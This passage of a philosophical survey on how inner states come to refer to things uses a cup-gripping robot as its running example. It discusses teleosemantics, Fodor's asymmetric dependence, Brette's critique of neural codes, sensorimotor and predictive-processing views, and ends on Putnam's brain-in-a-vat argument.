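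C still carries a full bit about the three sensors, because together they determine it. A critic can therefore say that C represents that at least two sensors have registered a cup. Dretske's answer was that some animals keep learning new signs of the same thing. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound and may later learn their smell. No fixed list of signals covers what its snake state responds to over time, but the state responds to snakes throughout. Garson adds that the rat has a mechanism whose function is to respond to whatever signals learning has recruited, but none whose function is to respond to the particular signals it uses now.

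That last description is still about signals, so a critic could say that the state means "a recruited signal is present". But we can't explain why learning recruits the smell and ignores the sound of rain without mentioning snakes. This is a good reason to say that the state is about the snake, though the argument now depends on why the mechanism works rather than on how many routes it has. The appeal to learning also seems to imply that innate perception has no distal content.

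Peter Schulte proposes a narrower solution for perception, based on constancy mechanisms. These keep a perceptual state stable while the signals change. For example, a tennis ball seems to stay the same size even though its image on the retina grows. Schulte takes the state to represent the least disjunctive of its normal causes, which here is the ball, the simplest common cause of all those images. Garson replies that this is a special case of Dretske's idea, with an ad hoc rule against disjunctions in place of learning. Schulte defended his version in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022).

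### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted an account of error that needed neither learning nor evolution. He noticed that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on mistakes. A bowl activates C only because it looks like a cup and cups activate C. If cups lost their power to activate C, bowls would lose theirs too. But the robot could learn to ignore bowls and go on responding to cups. On Fodor's theory, C refers to cups if three conditions hold:

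1. It is a law that cups activate C.
2. If anything else activates C, its power to do so depends on the power of cups to do so, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and isn't merely a matter of which link came first.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but nobody thinks salivation refers to food.

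The theory gives the wrong answer when applied to the image of the cup. If images of cups could no longer activate C, neither could cups. But if someone changed how all cups look, cups would stop activating C while the old images would still activate it. The cup's link to C therefore depends on the image's link, so by Fodor's test C refers to the image. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, adding that cups produce many different images and sounds doesn't help much. Removing one of these links would leave the others working, so there might be no basic law on which all the others depend, and then C would refer to nothing.

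An engineer could also activate C by writing a 1 into the right place in memory, even if cups had never affected C. Brain surgeons could do much the same with electrodes. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa used such cases to argue that real inner states will rarely meet the second condition. Several critics also ask what would make bowls' power to activate C depend on cups' power to do so. The natural answer, that the robot mistakes bowls for cups, presupposes that C already means "cup".

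### What the user of a signal needs

Ruth Millikan focuses on how a signal is used rather than what causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treats every representation as a message between a producer and a consumer that selection or learning has fitted to work together. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger at that place and time, so the splash represents danger there and then. This holds even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as enough of them accompanied real danger. Her account can therefore handle the case of the bees and droneflies, because the presence of bees made avoidance worthwhile.

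In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) cites field research in which monkeys responded to leopard alarms by running up trees, to eagle alarms by looking up and to snake alarms by looking down. He takes each call to be true when circumstances make its hearers' response appropriate.

This directly answers the distality problem. In the robot, the consumer of C is the routine that moves the arm and closes the gripper. That routine succeeds when a cup is in front of the robot. A photograph can produce the same image on the chip, but the gripper then closes on paper or air. Likewise, a frog gets no nourishment from light or from images on its retina. C may carry 1 bit about the image and 0.53 bits about the cup, but on Millikan's theory this difference doesn't matter, because success depends on the cup.

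The answer may be too narrow or too broad. The gripper only needs a handle it can hold, even if the rest of the cup is missing, so C might mean only "graspable handle". Success also depends on many other conditions. A frog that catches an infected fly, or catches a healthy one while a crow stands nearby, may gain nothing. Critics say that the frog's state should then mean something like "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that it could mean this only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to signs of infection and of crows. That seems reasonable, but it brings the causes of the signal back into a theory that seemed to depend on its effects.

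Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu raises a related worry. The kimu are imaginary animals, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a pleasant brain state that responds to red. Each morning these kimu climb a hill to see something red, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, even though the kimu may never have seen one and would run to a red flag in a crowd of them. Millikan accepts this result, pointing out that a tortoise can think of its food as food even though the property of being nutritious can't act on its eyes.

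### Frogs, flies and pellets

Karen Neander thinks Millikan assigns contents like these to perception too early. A frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving, but it cannot respond to nutrition as such. Neander holds that a perceptual state represents what the system has the function of responding to. Natural selection could only favour responses that frogs had, so the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving.

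The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several accounts of what a frog's state represents when the frog snaps at a small lead pellet flying past. Whether the snap counts as a mistake depends on the account.

| Content of the frog's state | Proposed by | Is snapping at the pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Millikan | Yes |
| A fly, or something close to it | Martínez | Yes |
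| Small, dark, moving frog food | Agar | Yes |
| Something small, dark and moving | Neander | No |
| Indeterminate among such candidates | Dennett | No definite answer |

Neander still allows for misrepresentation. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which aren't small, dark, moving things. She also argues that the contents she proposes are the ones scientists need to explain how frogs see. In mainstream theories of vision, the brain works out what a thing looks like before what it is good for. She and Millikan may both be right, but about different states, since a frog's visual system and its prey-catching system have different jobs.

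Neander's solution to the distality problem is that selection favours responses to nearby causes *as a means* of responding to more distant ones. Frogs evolved to respond to patterns of light as a way of responding to small moving things, not the other way round. If the robot's learning process favours C's response to certain images because this is a way of responding to cups, C represents cups. The bits calculated above don't reflect this asymmetry, because the image carries exactly as much information about the cup as the cup does about the image.

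Schulte argues that this principle can make perceptions represent things that are too remote. Suppose that some insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads evolve to catch red insects because toads need potassium. The toads respond to red as a means of responding to potassium, so Neander's principle implies that they see the insects as rich in potassium, although she wanted perception to represent only surface features. By the same reasoning, C could refer to whatever reward the robot gets for gripping a cup, rather than to the cup.

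Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics (2018) is the most developed recent relative of Millikan's theory. On his account, a system has representations if it produces an outcome across a range of inputs and conditions, if selection, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilised that outcome, and if the system produces it by exploiting relations between its inner states and the world. The robot meets these conditions if it can grip cups in different positions and lighting, if feedback has reinforced this behaviour, and if it relies on C's correlation with cups. Shea also allows an engineer's design to take the place of learning, although C's being about cups would then depend partly on the engineer's thoughts being about them.

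Another exploitable relation is a match in structure between inner states and things outside. Newman showed that such matches are extremely easy to find. Shea's condition excludes most of them, because the agent must exploit the match. A robot that finds its way with an inner map, for example, exploits only the match between the map and the room.

Tyler Burge objects that function-based theories imply that representations are almost everywhere, including in plants and bacteria, where he thinks they explain nothing. Shea's theory does seem to imply that some plants have representations. Under his theory, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes has none, but a plant that also closes them when the light changes meets the minimum requirement for responding to a range of inputs.

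### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produced a perfect physical duplicate of him. Swampman, as Davidson called it, talks and acts as Davidson would, and nobody can tell them apart. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If inner states get their functions from past selection or learning, then none of Swampman's states has a function, and he has no beliefs about anything. Many people find this absurd. The same could happen to the robot. A duplicate that formed by accident would pick up cups as well as the original does, yet its state C would refer to nothing. (Copying the original's software into a second robot is different, because the copy exists partly as a result of the original's success.)

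Millikan and Neander accept the conclusion and argue that the contrary intuition is false. People in 1700 might have thought there could be water that wasn't H₂O, and they would have been wrong, because being H₂O is what makes something water. In the same way, a certain history may be what makes a state a belief. Neander adds that, in nature, anything as intricate as an eye has come from selection, so people automatically see purpose in Swampman's eyes. Papineau says instead that his theory identifies what beliefs are in the actual world and needn't hold for merely possible creatures. Schulte objects that a theory of what intentionality consists in can't have even a possible exception.

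Consciousness makes Swampman harder to dismiss. If experience depends only on the brain's present state, Swampman has the same experiences as Davidson. It may then seem to him that something red is in front of him, which is already a state with content. Papineau and Neander reply that a being can have experiences without genuine intentionality, while Dretske denied that experience depends only on the brain's present state.

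Others give up the appeal to history. Bence Nanay says that a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, and Gualtiero Piccinini ties functions to regular contributions to goals such as survival. Both approaches can make function depend less on the past, though critics doubt that they give a workable notion of function. History seems to explain why the original robot has C better than it explains what C does now. The accidental duplicate's gripper closes on the handle for the same present reasons as the original's, and unlike a brain in a vat, the duplicate has real cups within reach.

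### Dennett on function and interpretation

Dennett agrees that content depends on function, but he denies that there are definite facts about what functions things have. In an example from 1987, a vending machine in the United States goes into a state Q when someone inserts a quarter. Its owner ships it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight also produces Q. In the United States, Q would have been a mistake if the Panamanian coin had caused it. Once people in Panama use the machine to accept the local coin, Q is correct when that coin causes it and a mistake when a quarter does. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and there may be no exact moment when the meaning of Q changed.

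Most people accept that what a vending machine's states refer to depends on how its owner uses it, because those states have only derived intentionality. Dennett argues that animals are in the same position, with natural selection in place of the owner. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, he imagines frogs in a zoo where keepers feed them by launching food pellets past them. Their descendants thrive without ever seeing a fly. The frogs' states presumably began by being about flies, or food, or small dark things, and may later have come to be about pellets. Dennett thinks no hidden fact settles what the states were first about or when they came to be about pellets.

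Dennett makes the same argument about people. Suppose someone wants to live in the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to look after her frozen body until then. The robot will have to make its own plans, perhaps including some she never foresaw, but its purposes derive from hers. Evolution likewise shaped people as machines for preserving their genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived for this reason, so is hers. He concludes that no intentionality is original in the sense Searle had in mind.

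Millikan and Neander reply that what selection favoured is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. But selection often favours a whole chain of effects. Neander herself describes an antelope population in which a change in haemoglobin increased oxygen uptake. This let the antelopes climb higher and reach richer pasture, which improved their health and their chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects, so history alone doesn't determine which one is *the* function. Frances Egan makes a similar complaint about content in *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, where she says that no informational or function-based account delivers the fine-grained, determinate content that people assume mental representations have.

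How much this matters depends on how far the remaining interpretations differ. Karl Bergman compares the uncertainty in the frog's case to ordinary vagueness. There may be no fact about whether C means "cup", "thing with a handle" or "graspable object", but C certainly doesn't mean "elephant". Someone who accepts that much indeterminacy can still hold that C refers to something outside the robot. The dispute over whether C refers to the cup or to its image on the chip is more serious, because the two lie on opposite sides of the interface.

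### Senses that don't measure the world

All these theories assume that the senses give the brain usable information about things outside the body. Akins (1996), in *Of sensory systems and the "aboutness" of mental states*, argues that many senses don't do this. Her main example is the sense of temperature. Unlike a thermometer, the skin doesn't always produce the same signal at the same temperature. If a person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

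The reason lies in how the receptors work. Some respond to warmth and others to cold, and their numbers vary greatly across the body. Parchment (2016), citing Akins's paper, reports in *Closing the Representational Gap* that the nose has eight cold receptors for every warm one and that the lips have almost only cold ones. A receptor can fire at the same rate at two different temperatures, one above and one below the temperature at which it fires fastest. When the temperature changes, it fires in a burst and then settles down. This would be poor design in a thermometer but makes sense in a system that protects the body, since a sudden change can be dangerous at any temperature and some parts of the body need more protection than others. Akins calls such senses "narcissistic" because they respond to how the world affects the organism, not to how the world is.

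A defender of function-based theories can accept most of this. Whether the skin is cooling dangerously fast is an objective matter, and a receptor's signal can be accurate or inaccurate about it. These receptors may therefore represent a relation between the body and its surroundings. Akins also notes that the nervous system keeps adjusting some receptors, such as those that register muscle stretch, so their signals have no fixed meaning. *Representation II*, a set of university lecture slides on her argument, asks what is wrong with detectors whose sensitivity varies, as long as whatever uses their signals takes the adjustment into account. The slides add that vision does produce representations of tables and chairs after a great deal of processing.

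Akins's evidence bears more directly on receptors than on a state like C, which comes after such processing. But it counts against the simple view that a sensor refers to some feature of the world and later states inherit that reference. Akins sees little reason to think that every sensory system can decode its own responses. If she is right, anyone who claims that C refers to cups has to show that the processing between the camera and C makes C depend on cups.

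### Armstrong's empirical test

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2018) proposes measuring how well a given symbol is grounded instead of asking how grounding is possible. Armstrong suggests that an inner variable is a symbol for an outer one, in a certain set of environments, if the outer variable can be predicted well from the inner one. Mutual information, the quantity in the cup calculation, is one way to measure how well the inner variable predicts the outer one.

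The definition depends on the set of environments. Suppose someone trains a neural network on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Within those pictures, its output predicts "cat" and "black" equally well, and Armstrong sees no real question about which it means. A picture of a white cat would distinguish the two. In a laboratory, a thermostat tracks the temperature, but it fails if its thermometer is left in the sun or someone swaps a wire. Armstrong says it is better described as measuring the current in the wire. A person who wants to know the temperature would move the thermometer into the shade, and a more intelligent agent could detect cleverer tricks. On this account, Searle's thermostat lacks beliefs about temperature because its inner state predicts temperature badly outside a narrow range of conditions.

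By this test, C might be a good symbol for cups when the table holds only cups and balls, a worse one when there are also bowls, and a poor one when someone holds up photographs. The test is useful to engineers, and it lets experiments help settle disputes about understanding. It doesn't solve the distality problem, because in any set of environments C will predict the robot's signals at least as well as it predicts cups. The test also leaves out function, so by its standard the predator's warning state is a poor symbol for bees when droneflies are common. And to check C against cups, someone must already be able to refer to cups.

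In 2020 Armstrong revised the proposal to remove the need for a list of features of the world. Each agent has only its private history of inputs and outputs, and a grounding function that turns this history into probabilities for its symbols. Suppose the engineer has a symbol for the number of people in a room, and she thinks the robot has one too. She counts the robot's symbol as perfectly grounded if her estimate of it agrees with her estimate of her own symbol, whatever her history. Armstrong regards this as far too strict in practice, because the engineer shouldn't trust the robot's count when she is in the room and the robot isn't. Judging whether a symbol is grounded therefore involves working out what the other agent can know.

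The revised test fits the robot's situation well, because neither party needs access to anything beyond its own signals. But it only compares one agent's symbols with another's. The engineer might even treat two of the robot's states as one symbol. In Armstrong's example, an agent feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold, and an observer uses the combination to predict the temperature, although the agent has no symbol for cold. With the test, the engineer can therefore identify which of the robot's states she can use as if they were about cups, but she has to assume that her own symbol is about cups.

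Researchers who try to read the inner states of neural networks meet the same problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a published conversation, considers a state that usually responds to horses but sometimes to a cow at night. If the state means whatever it correlates with, it means "horse or cow at night". One speaker proposes looking instead at what training optimised the state to do, as Millikan would. A reader objects that a system can be wrong about things that played no part in its evolution, and suggests that the state is mistaken when it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a torch would reveal. On this view, C's response to a bowl would be a mistake because the robot expects to feel a handle and its gripper closes on nothing.

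## Reference through expected results of action

If C's response to a bowl is a mistake because the gripper closes on nothing, then what C means depends partly on the results the robot expects from its movements. Some psychologists and neuroscientists base their whole account of reference on such expectations. They think coded signals seem puzzling only because people treat them as a message about the world that the agent has to decipher, and no agent could decipher a code that nobody had taught it.

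### Why content can't begin with a code

Bickhard, in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, calls the view he rejects encodingism. By an encoding he means a symbol that has content because it corresponds to something. "Code" is a clearer word for this, since "encoding" has so far meant the mapping from the world to the signals. His argument goes like this:

1. A code stands in for another representation. In Morse, three dots stand for the letter S, and they mean something only to people who already know what S is.
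2. A code can stand in for another code, but the chain must end somewhere. Whatever is at the bottom must have content that it doesn't borrow.
3. Suppose that the bottom item, X, is also a code. It has nothing left to stand in for, so one can say only that X represents whatever X represents. That gives it no content.
4. Natural correspondences, such as the one between cups and C, don't help. They exist wherever there are physical laws, and one of them becomes a code only for someone who knows about it and already knows what the symbol corresponds to.
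5. At some point in the history of the universe, representation arose from things that represented nothing.
6. So the first representations can't have been codes.

Bickhard thinks this explains why some old problems look insoluble. Fodor argued that learning can't produce basic concepts, so people must be born with them. Bickhard replies that if these concepts were codes, evolution couldn't produce them either, because the obstacle is logical. Sceptics argue that people can check their representations only against other representations. Bickhard agrees that this would be true if all representations were codes, and concludes that people's basic contact with the world doesn't consist of codes. Mirski and Bickhard (2019), in *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor*, argue that encodingism harms any model of cognition that adopts it.

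The fourth step is the weakest. Dretske and Millikan would say that C's correspondence with cups, together with C's function, can be enough for C to represent cups, even if nobody knows about the correspondence. Requiring the robot to know what C corresponds to replaces the content question with the knowledge question. It also leads to the regress that Searle faced when he required the man in the room to know what a character stood for. Bickhard's argument does succeed against the simpler view that a state represents cups merely by correlating with them.

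### What C leads the robot to expect

Bickhard's alternative separates contact with the environment from content. Suppose the robot has a routine of looking at an object from several angles and nudging it, which always ends in one of two internal states, C or D. The final state depends partly on the object, so the routine sorts situations into two groups. Bickhard counts this as contact with the environment, but C has no content yet, because nothing in the robot specifies what the situations that lead to C have in common.

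C gets its content from what the robot does next. If the robot's goal is to lift the object, C makes it reach for a handle, while D makes it close the gripper around the whole object. C therefore indicates that reaching for a handle will work here. Put in terms of signals, C carries an expectation such as this:

*If the arm reaches and the gripper closes, the touch sensor will read above 50 within two seconds.*

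The robot can have this expectation without anyone telling it what C corresponds to. It can also discover that the expectation is false when a bowl activates C and the touch reading stays near zero. Bickhard thinks it is essential that the robot itself can detect the failure. If only an observer could tell that C was wrong, C would have content only for the observer.

Bickhard's theory requires only that the robot be organised in the right way now, whereas Millikan's requires a history of success. On Bickhard's account, the C-state of an accidental duplicate would therefore have the same content as the original's.

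### Brette's case against neural codes

The neuroscientist Romain Brette makes a similar argument about his own field in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), where he objects to the common claim that neurons encode features of the world. The usual evidence for such claims is a tuning curve, which measures how a neuron's firing rate varies with one feature of a stimulus (Brette, *Some propositions for future spatial hearing research (II)*).

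Suppose an experimenter plays the same tone to an animal from different directions. One neuron fires 20 times a second when the tone comes from straight ahead and 40 times when it comes from 30 degrees to the right. The experimenter can infer a direction of 30 degrees from a rate of 40, but only because she kept the loudness constant. If a louder tone doubles the neuron's rate, 40 could also mean a loud tone from straight ahead. The animal's brain receives the impulses but not the experimenter's loudness setting. This illustrates Brette's claim that a neural code depends on experimental details that the spike count doesn't carry.

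Real neurons are at least this ambiguous. *Neural coding*, Brette's (2019) response to critics, discusses neurons that were supposed to encode the difference in loudness between the two ears but also respond to differences in timing, to overall loudness and to the mix of frequencies. Tuning in the visual cortex changes with the task an animal is doing, and many sensory neurons fire less and less while a stimulus stays the same. A correlation with something in the outside world is very weak evidence of a code. Heart cells fire faster when a person runs faster, but few people would say that they encode running speed.

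Like Bickhard, Brette argues that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its elements stand for. He thinks perceptual systems must instead build information from relations between signals and actions. For example, if a sound comes from 30 degrees to the right, turning the head 30 degrees to the right will make it equally loud in both ears. This relation holds for both loud and soft sounds, but no single firing rate expresses it. An animal that has learned the relation can predict how turning its head will change what it hears.

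Some of Brette's own evidence also supports the other side. In *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization*, Goodman, Benichoux and Brette tested several ways of working out a sound's direction from neural responses. One theory held that the brain compares the total activity of two groups of neurons, one in each hemisphere. Those totals were not enough for realistic sounds, but methods that used differences in tuning between individual cells worked well. So a single rate can leave out details that a large group of neurons carries.

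### Brette's critics

The journal published 27 commentaries on Brette's article. In one of them, *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, Barack and Jaegle (2019) dispute two of his claims. The first is that only a whole organism has functions. They point out that biologists routinely assign functions to parts, as when they say that the heart circulates the blood. The second is that coding assumes a one-way chain of causes, while the brain and its surroundings affect each other in loops. They reply that one thing can encode another, in the sense of carrying information about it, even when the causes run in a loop. They add that engineers have used networks that work in discrete steps to produce handwriting and speech and to control robots.

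Brette replies with an example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two of them would turn together, but the three can't turn at all, and nobody could discover this by studying them in pairs. The example shows that one has to consider how the whole system is arranged. Barack and Jaegle can accept this point, because the explanation of why the gears jam still includes what each gear does to its neighbours.

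Another commentator, the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, argued that an animal navigating by the sun must subtract the sun's current direction from the direction it wants to go, so its brain must encode both angles. Brette answers that the evidence is only behavioural and shows that the animal acts *as if* it did the subtraction. That is a fair reply to the claim about subtraction. But if the animal stays on course while the sun moves across the sky, something inside it must compensate for that movement. Brette's arguments don't rule out that this inner process is about the sun.

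Cao and Rathkopf (2019), in *Modest and immodest neural codes*, take a position in between. They think Brette's arguments work against "immodest" codes, which neuroscientists attribute to the signals they study, but not against "modest" codes, which neurons may learn for themselves. They expect modest codes to explain only a limited amount. In the robot, the engineer's label "cup" would be an immodest code for C, and whatever the gripping routine has learned to do with C might be a modest one.

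Brette accepts some form of representation, though some commentators took him to reject it altogether. A cat can hear a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second and then turn its eyes to where the click came from. By then the sound is over, so the cat can't be following it. Brette concludes that behaviour depends on abstract properties such as the position of a source, and he favours Bickhard's view that representing such properties means anticipating interactions.

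What an animal anticipates depends on its body and habits. Brette mentions a picture book in which a frog thinks a potty is a bathtub, a dog thinks it is a bowl and a mouse thinks it is a slide. A robot with a suction pad would likewise expect different things of a cup than a robot with a gripper, so on this view their cup symbols would differ in content. It is also unclear how expectations about action could give anyone thoughts about distant galaxies. Bickhard allows agents to build codes on top of their expectations, and he says that interesting cases will be complex in practice. Brette admits that his view raises more questions than it answers.

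### Perception as a skill

In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed an account of perception along these lines in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*. They argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world, and that it depends on practical mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensory signals change with movement. Some contingencies are typical of a particular sense. For example, closing the eyes cuts off sight but doesn't affect hearing. Others are typical of an object's shape or position.

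O'Regan and Noë imagine engineers exploring a shipwreck with a remote-controlled vessel. A sea monster mixes up the vessel's cables, so the screens and dials no longer make sense. The engineers can work out the connections by sending commands and watching what changes. If a group of readings shifts whenever a certain motor runs, that motor may be turning a camera. O'Regan and Noë think the brain faces a similar task. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because the engineers already know about cameras and shipwrecks. Still, algorithms that start without such knowledge have derived some facts about space from signals and movements.

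Movement can also distinguish a cup from a photograph that produces the same image. When a camera moves sideways by a distance b, the image of a point at depth Z shifts by

shift = F × b / Z

where F is the focal length in pixels. Suppose F is 600 pixels and the camera moves 0.1 metres. The image of a cup 0.5 metres away shifts by 120 pixels, and the image of a wall 2 metres away by 30. If the robot is looking at a flat photograph 0.5 metres away, the printed cup and the printed wall both shift by 120. The two scenes look alike from the starting position, but a robot that has mastered the relevant contingencies expects a different result from moving the camera in each case.

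It isn't clear what "mastery" means here. If it means knowing *that* signals change in certain ways, it already has content and so can't explain where content comes from. If it is only a skill, quite simple machines have it. O'Regan and Noë accept that even a missile guidance system has a kind of mastery of tracking aircraft, but they add that a creature is visually aware only if it also uses such mastery in thinking and planning. Experiments comparing active and passive perceivers test how much perception depends on an agent's own movement.

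### Is the expected result just another signal?

The most natural objection to all these theories is that a touch reading is a number, just like a camera reading. C was supposed to be about a cup, but it seems to be about a number above 50. Searle's man in the robot's head could learn which numbers usually arrive after he sends out certain others and still not know that any of them had to do with cups.

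The objection is easier to assess with some cases in which C is active and the robot reaches out and closes its gripper.

| What the robot faces | Does the expected touch signal come? | Is a cup there? |
|---|---|---|
| A cup | Yes | Yes |
| A bowl in poor light | No | No |
| A photograph of a cup | No | No |
| A handle on a stand, with no cup | Yes | No |
| A cup, when the touch sensor is broken | No | Yes |
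| A photograph, while someone feeds current into the touch sensor's wire | Yes | No |

In the last three cases, the expectation is true without a cup or false with one. Philosophers met the same difficulty in the 1940s. Clarence Irving Lewis held that a statement about a physical object means that certain actions would lead to certain experiences. In 1948 Roderick Chisholm objected that no experience follows from the presence of an object alone, because the observer and the conditions must also be normal, and those are further facts about the physical world. Similarly, a cup produces the touch signal only if the sensor works, so "there is a cup" can't be equivalent to a list of expected signals.

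Defenders can reply that C creates many expectations. The robot may also expect the object to have a certain weight and to hold water, and a handle on a stand would not meet these expectations. If the touch sensor is broken, the robot will get no reading from balls or lamps either, which suggests that the sensor is at fault. More expectations make accidental matches less likely, but someone who tampered with enough wires could still produce all the expected signals.

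A better reply uses the formula S = f(M, E) to work out what makes an expectation true. An expectation that motor signals m will produce sensor signals s is true exactly when the environment belongs to this set:

{E : f(m, E) = s}

As long as the robot's body and sensors stay the same, the expectation therefore divides possible states of the *environment* into those that would make it true and those that would make it false. If we change the code by applying any invertible function h to the sensor signals, the robot will expect h(s) instead of s, but the same states will make its expectation true, because h(f(m, E)) equals h(s) exactly when f(m, E) equals s. The robot doesn't have to decipher the signals for its expectations to depend on the world in this way. Putnam's rotated assignments don't undermine this result, because f is the physical process that produces the signals and not just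 any relation with the right pattern.

A critic can still answer that an expectation can depend on something without being about it. A forecast that a barometer's needle will drop comes true only if the air pressure falls, but the forecast is about the needle. Similarly, C's expectation might depend on the cup but be about the touch reading.

Part of the answer is that the robot needn't have any symbol for its touch sensor. Brette says in *Some propositions for future spatial hearing research (III)* that cells receiving neural impulses just react to them, and only the experimenter reads them as a code. Likewise, the engineer can look at the robot's signals, but the robot only uses them. This is a good reason to doubt that C refers to signals, but it doesn't show that C refers to cups.

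The rest of the answer must come from what the robot needs. If its battery is running down, a false signal that it is charging won't keep it running. Success therefore depends on the world and not only on signals, as in Millikan's theory. This challenges Bickhard's requirement that the agent be able to detect its own errors, because a robot with a faked charging signal may notice nothing before it stops. But Bickhard requires only that errors be *potentially* detectable. In the most defensible version of the theory, C's content depends on what success requires, and the robot uses fallible signals to find out whether it has succeeded.

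Even this version settles only under what conditions C is true, not which object C refers to. Whenever the robot can lift a cup by its handle, it can also lift something that has a cup's near side as an attached part, so Quine's problem about rabbits and their parts remains. And if two environments would produce the same signals whatever the robot did, its expectations about signals could not distinguish them.

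### Hohwy and Clark on the sensory boundary

The same issue divides supporters of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals. In such a system, an inner model produces a predicted signal Ŝ, and the system compares it with the signal S that actually arrives:

prediction error = S − Ŝ

The system can reduce the error by changing its model, which is how the theory explains perception. In a version of the theory called active inference, the system can also act to make the prediction come true. For example, if the robot predicts a touch signal while its gripper is open, it can close the gripper.

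Critics asked why such an agent wouldn't stay in a dark room, where it could predict everything. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*, give the standard reply that an agent's model can also predict rewarding states. An animal whose model predicts food will have large prediction errors in an empty dark room.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy argues that predictive processing leaves the mind secluded behind its sensory boundary. The brain has to infer the causes of its signals from the signals themselves, and it can't go round them to check. Action doesn't remove the boundary, since the brain learns the results of an action only from further signals. Supporters often express this idea with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates others statistically. If I is the state inside the robot's computer, then

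p(I, E | S, M) = p(I | S, M) × p(E | S, M)

In other words, for someone who already knows the sensor and motor signals, the computer's inner state provides no further information about the environment.

Andy Clark accepts much of this theory but rejects Hohwy's picture of the mind. He argues that prediction opens the mind to the world because it mainly guides action. In one of his examples, a baseball fielder can reach a high ball by running so that the ball seems to move through the visual field at a steady speed, without working out where it will land. Prediction here helps the fielder adjust to the ball's movement and doesn't require a detailed inner copy of its flight.

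Baltieri and Buckley take a view close to Clark's. They say an agent's model can be a simple description of how the agent's actions and signals are related, and needn't be an accurate picture of the world. They present this as support for Brette. He isn't persuaded, because he thinks the theory still relies on codes. Its equations use abstract variables, without an explanation of how these relate to processes in the body.

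Hohwy's argument is mainly about the knowledge question. It implies that the robot can't check its beliefs about cups without using its interface, but this doesn't prevent C from referring to cups. Hohwy himself holds that the brain's model represents the hidden causes of its signals. Clark is right that a fielder can catch a ball without modelling its whole flight, but this doesn't refute Hohwy, since the fielder would run the same way if someone faked all the signals.

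More recent work questions whether Markov blankets can settle the dispute. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the blanket began as a tool for simplifying statistical models. Treating it as a real boundary between a mind and the world requires philosophical assumptions that the mathematics doesn't provide. Marco Facchin (2021) similarly argues that Markov blankets can't show whether a mind extends beyond the body. An engineer could draw a blanket around the robot's computer, or a wider one that includes the camera and the arm. She could also draw one around a computer whose signals all came from a simulation.

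## What a brain in a vat or a simulated robot would refer to

Externalists hold that two agents with the same inner workings and the same signals can have symbols that refer to different things if they live in different surroundings. Putnam's 1975 Twin Earth story persuaded many philosophers of this. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*, Oscar lives on Earth and knows no chemistry. Toscar, his inner duplicate, lives on a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks just like water but has a different molecular structure, XYZ. Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, while Toscar's refers to XYZ. Putnam thinks this was already true in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart.

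Toscar at least has a real liquid in front of him, while a brain in a vat has only what a computer simulates.

### The ant, the machine and the vat

Putnam opened *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an ant that crawls across a beach and leaves a line that happens to look like Winston Churchill. Few people would claim that the ant had referred to Churchill, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* says. Putnam used the example to show that resembling something isn't enough to represent it, and he thought the same was true of words and mental images.

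Putnam then adapts Alan Turing's test into a test for reference. Someone exchanges messages with an unseen partner and tries to find out whether the partner's words refer to things as people's words do. Putnam imagines a machine that passes by producing fluent text about the New England countryside, although it has no sense organs and couldn't recognise an apple or a cow. Two such machines could keep exchanging messages even if everything else in the world disappeared. He concludes that the machine's word "apple" doesn't refer to apples, just as the ant's line doesn't refer to Churchill, so passing the test doesn't show that a partner's words refer.

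The brain in a vat has more than this machine. Putnam supposes that all sentient creatures are, and always have been, brains in a vat of nutrients. A computer sends impulses to their nerve endings and adjusts them to the impulses that come back, so a brain that tries to raise its hand seems to see the hand go up. The machinery came about by chance, which means that no outside programmer could have lent the brains' words a meaning. Putnam grants that these brains are conscious and intelligent, but argues that they can't truly think that they are brains in a vat:

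1. A word refers to something only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them.
2. The brain's word "vat" has no such connection to real vats. A real vat keeps the brain alive, but it supports the brain's use of every other word just as much.
3. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought isn't about real brains and vats. At most it is about the brains and vats that appear in its simulated experience, or about whatever in the computer produces them.
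4. In that simulated life, the brain has a body and walks about. It isn't a brain in a vat of the simulated kind, so its thought is false.
5. The same thought is also false if the thinker is an ordinary person.
6. So nobody who has always been in a vat, and nobody who has never been in one, can think it truly.

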